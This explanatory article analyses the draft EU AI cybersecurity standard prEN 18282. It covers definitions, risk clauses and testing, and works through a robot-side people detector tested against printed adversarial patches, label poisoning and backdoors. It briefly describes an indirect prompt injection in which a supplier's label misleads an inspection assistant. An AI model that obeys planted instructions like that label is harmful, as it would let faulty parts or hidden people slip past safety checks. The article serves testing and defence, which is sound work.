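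The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. The requirements are in clauses 5 to 12, which only buyers of the full draft can read. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), costs at least €149.80. Public descriptions by standards bodies add little. For example, SFS Finnish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026) mentions requirements and controls against data poisoning, model manipulation, adversarial attacks and unauthorised interference, but readers can learn this from the headings. Outsiders therefore know about clauses 5 to 12 almost entirely from their headings and page numbers.

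### A late draft with a shortcut

The draft reached the enquiry stage, in which national bodies vote and comment, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The German enquiry closed on 15 July, and by early December the result of the European vote did not appear to be public. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, and describes the rest as still under development.

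EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Complying with it gives a presumption of conformity only with the Act's article on quality management, so it doesn't show that a people detector resists attacks.

CEN-CENELEC plans to publish prEN 18282 on 12 January 2027, which looks optimistic. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to publication, and at that pace prEN 18282 would come out around May 2027. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several of the AI standards were expected only by April 2027. The European Commission was preparing guidelines to fill the gap, but guidelines don't give a presumption of conformity. Machinery manufacturers will therefore probably have no cited cybersecurity standard when their interim right to rely on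 AI Act standards starts on 20 January 2027.

The first edition may also keep mistakes that reviewers have already found. Because the AI standards were late, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a draft if its enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If an engineer pointed out in June 2026 that a test was too weak, manufacturers might still gain a presumption of conformity by passing that test in 2027.

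The presumption would cover only part of what a vision system needs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a cited standard includes an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. The FAQ lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for standards, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a draft, prEN 18281, on how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision. Different standards could therefore apply to a people detector that fails in evening light and one that fails against an adversarial patch.

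### What counts as an attack

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is artificial noise that misleads image recognition. The draft also defines model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. Both terms appear in the heading on measures, so the draft very probably covers a bright patch on a jacket, even if a manufacturer argues that the patch is not a small perturbation.

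Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system uses during operation, so it covers PatchCore's memory bank. Adding image features from a cracked part to the bank counts as poisoning, even though the neural network stays the same.

The draft defines model poisoning more broadly than the Act, which mentions only pre-trained components used in training. The draft also includes manipulation of the model's parameters, its design and the training process. It therefore covers a backdoor in a finished model, which might count only as a "model flaw" under the Act.

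The draft also defines "model flaw", a term that critics of the Act had called unclear, as an exploited weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation. It adopts the broad reading, in which the causes can include deliberate design choices as well as programming errors. The definition leaves open how much weakness is acceptable, since attackers can exploit the design of almost any neural network.

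Two of the defined attacks are easy to overlook in a factory. In a model deserialization attack, a downloaded model file contains malicious code that runs when a program loads the file. An attacker could take control of the plant's vision computer before the model inspects any parts, and robustness tests would not reveal the problem. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI system later processes. For example, a supplier's label that reads "this part has already passed inspection" could mislead an inspection assistant that processes both images and language.

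The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional security to other standards and laws, so a camera with a password built into its software could meet every clause. A manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence, for example under IEC 62443, for the network, the accounts and the controller.

### From circumstances to risks

In clauses 5 to 9, the provider works from a description of the system to a list of risks. The headings suggest that the provider describes the system's purpose, surroundings and assets in clause 6, looks for vulnerabilities in clause 7, and identifies threats in clause 8. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a detector's dependence on the texture of clothing, and a threat is something an attacker could do with that weakness, such as printing a patch. Clauses 7 and 8 both end with a subclause on links, so the documentation should let a reader trace each weakness to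 a threat and a measure.

The draft lists AI-specific assets in a normative annex, so the list is part of the requirements. A provider probably can't leave training data or model weights out of the analysis just because they stay on its own server. The draft also recommends organisational controls, such as including AI in the company's information security procedures, but these are in an informative annex and aren't binding.

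Under clause 9 of prEN 18282, the provider decides which risks matter and which to accept. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of the loss and the probability of the incident. That could conflict with prEN 50742, the draft on machinery, which bars designers from considering how likely an attempted attack is. For example, a manufacturer might rate the replacement of a people detector's model file as a low risk under prEN 18282 because such attacks seem rare, but would still have to protect the file under prEN 50742. The definition allows that low rating, although clause 9 may rule it out.

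The results feed into the provider's overall risk management, which another unfinished standard, prEN 18228, covers. This is sensible for machinery because a measure against attacks can create other dangers. For example, an alarm that suddenly stops a robot could make it drop a heavy part.

### Measures, and the freedom to replace them

Clause 10 takes up about 12 pages, more than any other clause. For each of the five kinds of attack in Article 15(5), it has headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. For a poisoned training set, a provider might:

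- prevent the attack by accepting images only from measured parts;
- detect it by looking for outliers;
- respond by stopping the next retraining;
- resolve it by restoring an earlier model;
- control it by limiting how many images any single source can add.

These examples are illustrations, because the public sample doesn't contain the measures. The draft defines "control" as limiting or managing an attack's consequences over time.

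The draft's introduction sets out four principles for applying it. According to Principle 3, some techniques are immature or don't exist for every kind of AI system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Principle 4 is that the measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks.

Some freedom of this kind is necessary. Randomised smoothing, for instance, can't certify a people detector against a printed patch. A rule requiring a mathematical guarantee would keep every such detector off the market, including those that make a workplace safer.

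Manufacturers could misuse "not reasonably attainable" to reject techniques that are merely expensive. A useful justification would identify the rejected technique, include measurements of how much it reduces accuracy or speed, and provide test results showing that the alternative reduces the same risk. For a patch attack, a laser scanner that stops the robot could meet that standard, but a sign telling workers to be careful would not. If the manufacturer assesses its own product, people outside the company may not read the justification until there is an accident or an inspection.

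The legal weight of Principle 3 is also uncertain. Under the drafting rules that CEN and CENELEC share with ISO and the IEC, an introduction can't contain requirements. A provider who wants to rely on the principle should therefore check whether clause 10 repeats it.

### Four pages about tests

The headings in Clause 11 (pages 36–39) include "life cycle triggers", presumably events that require a new test, such as retraining. The draft has no normative references, so it doesn't require anyone to use the methods in ISO/IEC 24029 or any other testing standard.

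Clause 11.4 concerns "poisoning resistance testing", which could mean either of two tests. A provider could plant bad images in a copy of its training data to see whether its staff and software find them, or it could train a model on the planted images and measure the damage. Neither test shows whether someone else has already poisoned the finished model.

Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, has separate headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. The last heading is a good sign, since a test result means little unless that assumption is stated.

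Clause 11.8 covers "composite and red-team testing". In a red-team test, a group plays the attacker and pursues a goal by whatever means it can find. "Composite" probably refers to combinations of attacks, such as a patch together with a dimmed lamp, though the heading doesn't define it.

Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, but objective criteria don't have to be numerical. For example, a detector that failed every test could still meet the objective criterion "The provider tested every attack it identified". Clause 11.9 shares a single page with two other subclauses and the beginning of clause 12, so it is very unlikely to contain a table of limits for different uses. Most likely the provider sets its own limits and explains them.

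### A camera beside a robot

Suppose a manufacturer sells a camera that monitors the floor beside a robot arm and stops the arm when it detects a person. The steps in this example follow the order of the headings in the draft standard prEN 18282, but the system, attacks, tests and pass marks are invented.

The detector builds on a public network that the manufacturer trained further with 20,000 images from customers' plants. Its weights don't change after delivery. A person approaching the arm must cross 2 metres of floor before reaching the point where the arm must begin stopping. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, this takes 1.25 seconds, during which the camera takes 25 pictures.

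The manufacturer lists five assets: the labelled training images, the public network, the finished model file, the detection threshold and the camera images. The main vulnerabilities are that patterns on clothing can influence the detector, an outside firm draws the boxes around people in the training images, and every machine contains a copy of the model. The table shows the resulting threats and tests, and what an assessor could reasonably ask to see.

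| Threat | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wears a printed patch that hides them | People in patched jackets walk across the strip | The patches, the attack's settings, and video of every walk |
| A labeller deletes the boxes around people with a certain sticker | Staff plant such images in a copy of the data and check whether the usual review finds them | A record of who labelled each image, and the review's hit rate |
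| The public network contains a backdoor or malicious code | A backdoor scan, and a first loading of the file on an isolated computer | The file's source and hash, and the scan report |
| A customer's contractor copies the model file | A tester tries to extract the file with an ordinary service login | The tester's report and a list of who holds the keys |
| An intruder replays pictures of an empty floor | A conventional security test, outside prEN 18282 | A reference to the file for IEC 62443 or prEN 50742 |

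The poisoning test begins with 20 planted images, in each of which the box around a person with a yellow sticker is missing. The manufacturer's staff normally recheck a random 5% of all labels. If they recognise every missing box they see, the chance that they find at least one of the 20 is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

With 100 planted images, a 5% recheck would have over a 99% chance of finding at least one, so a test with many poisoned images would make the review look better than it is. The manufacturer then trains a model on the data with the 20 images still in it and has people with yellow stickers walk across the strip. If the model fails to detect them, 20 images are enough for a real attack, and a 5% recheck is too small. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the manufacturer would need to recheck about 14% of the data, or 2,800 images. The result applies to yellow stickers,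 and a different trigger might need fewer images.

For the patch test, the manufacturer assumes white-box access because it sells the same model in every machine, so an attacker can buy one, extract the model file and design a patch against it. A black-box test would be enough only for a claim about outsiders who have never had access to a machine, and the documentation would have to state that limit. The manufacturer optimises several patches against the detector, prints them on jackets and selects the strongest in short trials. It also runs the same method against an older detector known to be weak. If the method fails there too, the attack is probably faulty, and the new detector's good result can't be taken as evidence that it resists patches.

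The obvious thing to measure is the share of pictures in which the detector finds the wearer, but this can mislead. Suppose a patch reduces that share to 20%. If the errors in the 25 pictures were independent, the chance of missing the person in all of them would be:

0.8²⁵ = 0.4%

In reality the jacket faces the camera at a similar angle throughout a walk, so the errors occur together. In the extreme case, the detector always misses 80% of wearers and always finds the other 20%. The share of misses per picture is the same, but four in five wearers reach the arm. The test should therefore count complete walks. If the strongest patch fails in all of 300 new walks, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the patch works in at most about 1% of such walks. At one walk a minute, this takes five hours per patch. The walks should also include different people, directions and lamp settings.

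For the red-team test, two outside specialists get a contractor's badge, a service login and two weeks. They succeed if either of them reaches the robot arm while it's moving at full speed. They might copy the model, print a patch designed to fool it and dim the lamp before walking in. The detector can pass separate tests with a patch and a dimmed lamp but fail when the two are combined.

Before any of these tests, the manufacturer writes down the pass criteria. The system must detect all 300 walks with the strongest patch, the review must have at least a 95% probability of finding the planted images, and the red team must not succeed. Setting these limits afterwards would make it too easy to call any result acceptable. The manufacturer also lists the events that require a new test, such as a new model version, a different lens or a published attack on the same public network.

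Suppose the patch gets three wearers past the detector. Adversarial training reduces these misses but doesn't eliminate them, and no available method guarantees detection at 20 pictures a second. The manufacturer could use Principle 3 and add a laser scanner that stops the arm whenever something enters the last metre. A patch on a jacket doesn't affect the scanner's distance measurement. The justification would include the results of the failed walks, the results after adversarial training, and a test in which the scanner stops the arm for the same three wearers.

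Clause 12 has headings for documenting the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use. In this case the instructions should tell the plant to keep the scanner switched on, maintain the tested lighting and not retrain the detector without new tests. An assessor shouldn't accept a mere statement that the system "resisted adversarial attacks". The strongest evidence would be a demonstration, in front of the assessor, that a new patch made by someone outside the manufacturer fails.

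### Four other documents

Other documents on AI security are already available, but none of them has the same legal role. The table compares them with prEN 18282.

| Document | Force | Scope | Content on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Draft; gives a presumption of conformity only once published and cited | Attacks on high-risk AI systems | Headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests, and for acceptance criteria |
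| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | Guidance | Security threats specific to AI, for any organisation | Advice, with no test to pass |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard with requirements | AI models and systems over their whole life | Security tests before release and before use, without a numerical limit |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Voluntary report | Names and categories for attacks and defences | No required tests |
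| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Voluntary; companies can obtain a certificate | The company's management of AI | The company defines its own checks |

ISO/IEC 27090 describes threats to AI systems and ways to detect and reduce them. CEN and CENELEC adapted its draft definitions of data poisoning and model theft for prEN 18282, so a manufacturer can use the two together without having to reconcile many terms. ISO/IEC 27090 is only guidance, so a supplier's claim to comply with it means little.

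ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has gone further with EN 304 223. The enquiry draft, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), was open for comment until November 2025. The final standard covers an AI system from design to the end of its life and sets duties for developers, vendors and operators, as Rescana's *ETSI EN 304 223* describes. Its baseline requirements are useful for the scratch camera, which isn't high-risk but is still vulnerable to poisoning. The standard isn't cited under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. It may still influence audits and purchasing, according to *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, a blog post by HackerOne, which sells security testing.

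It requires developers and operators of AI systems to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which could be particularly useful to a factory. A researcher who finds a patch that hides people from a detector then knows whom to tell and how the company will handle the report. Without such a policy, the manufacturer might first learn about the patch from a public video.

The taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For models that classify or detect things, its main groups are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The taxonomy is a good starting point for clause 11.5. In the people detector example, a test plan could state the goal (walking past undetected), the capability (choosing one's clothes) and the knowledge (the model file). The taxonomy doesn't specify how many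 walks to test, but it does describe the limits of known defences, which helps a provider who has to justify an alternative measure.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI systems. To be certified, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess AI risks, define how it checks its systems and improve its procedures over time. This can prevent ordinary failures, such as nobody being in charge of rechecking labels. However, a certified company can still sell a detector that a simple patch defeats if its procedures don't require a patch test. Buyers should therefore treat the certificate as evidence about the supplier's organisation and ask for test results separately.

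### Should a standard set a number?

Critics often say that such documents don't specify how robust a system must be. *Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 paper on the AI Act, argues that the Act doesn't specify clearly enough what robustness means or how to assess it, which leaves providers with little concrete direction. It adds that the planned standards are too general to fix this. The same argument applies equally to security tests.

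If each provider sets its own acceptance criteria, a factory comparing two people detectors might find that both suppliers claim conformity with the same standard after very different tests. One supplier may have tested white-box patches on 300 walks, while the other ran FGSM once on ten photographs. The more careful supplier then has higher costs and perhaps a worse-looking report, because stronger attacks find more failures.

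The usual reply is that no single number suits every system. *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommended basing security requirements on an analysis of the particular system and, where needed, on standards for its sector. The factory examples support this, since a limit of two brightness levels on pixel changes doesn't cover an attack with a printed jacket, and a camera that inspects for scratches has no use for a limit on how often people walk past undetected.

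Two identical people detectors can need different limits on how often an attack may fool them, depending on the machine's other protections. Suppose a patch gets its wearer past the camera in 1% of attempts. If the camera is the only protection, one attempt in 100 succeeds, which could be unacceptable. Adding a laser scanner that the patch doesn't affect and that misses one person in 1,000 reduces this to one attempt in 100,000, which could make the camera's 1% reasonable.

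Another drawback of naming a particular attack in a standard is that manufacturers would design their models to withstand that attack. A stronger method than AutoAttack already exists, and a limit written into a European standard could stay in force for years after attackers had switched to newer methods.

These are good reasons against one universal threshold, but they don't justify a standard with no minimum. A general standard could still require every report to state the attacker's knowledge, the permitted change, the number of independent trials and an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. It could also require at least one adaptive attack. These requirements could apply whether the system inspects castings or detects people, and they would make the two suppliers' reports comparable. Clause 11.9 may contain such requirements, though they would have to be brief.

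Numerical limits fit better in standards for a particular kind of machine. Machinery engineers already use graded limits, such as the performance levels in ISO 13849-1, where greater danger requires a lower failure rate. A standard for people-detecting cameras could do the same, with a stricter limit on undetected walks if nothing else stops the machine. *Lost in Vagueness* recommends a similar division, with general standards for shared terms and principles, separate standards for each field, and an updatable repository of methods, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. But DIN describes prEN 18282 as not specific to any sector, so any limits for machinery would have to come from another committee.

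Such a standard could specify how a laboratory makes new patches for each model. It could not rely on a fixed set of test jackets, because manufacturers could train their detectors on those patterns. The manufacturer would have to give the laboratory the model file, and the laboratory would need staff who can build adaptive attacks. This would cost far more than testing a light curtain with a standard object, and the expense would burden small manufacturers most.

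People also disagree about who should make these choices. *The risk of unreliable standards* points out that CEN and CENELEC receive the Commission's request for standards and also belong to the advisory body consulted on it, but leaves open how much this affects their influence over the result. The arrangement is useful because the people who write standards know what is feasible, but it also lets them help define their own task.

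Outsiders can't easily check how the committee uses that influence. A complainant told the European Ombudsman that the public has no access to the agendas, minutes or membership of the committee responsible for the AI standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies become more transparent. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it hasn't decided whether the same applies to records of how committees wrote them. Once prEN 18282 is final and cited, people should therefore be able to obtain the wording of clause 11.9, though perhaps not the reasons for any limit it contains or omits.
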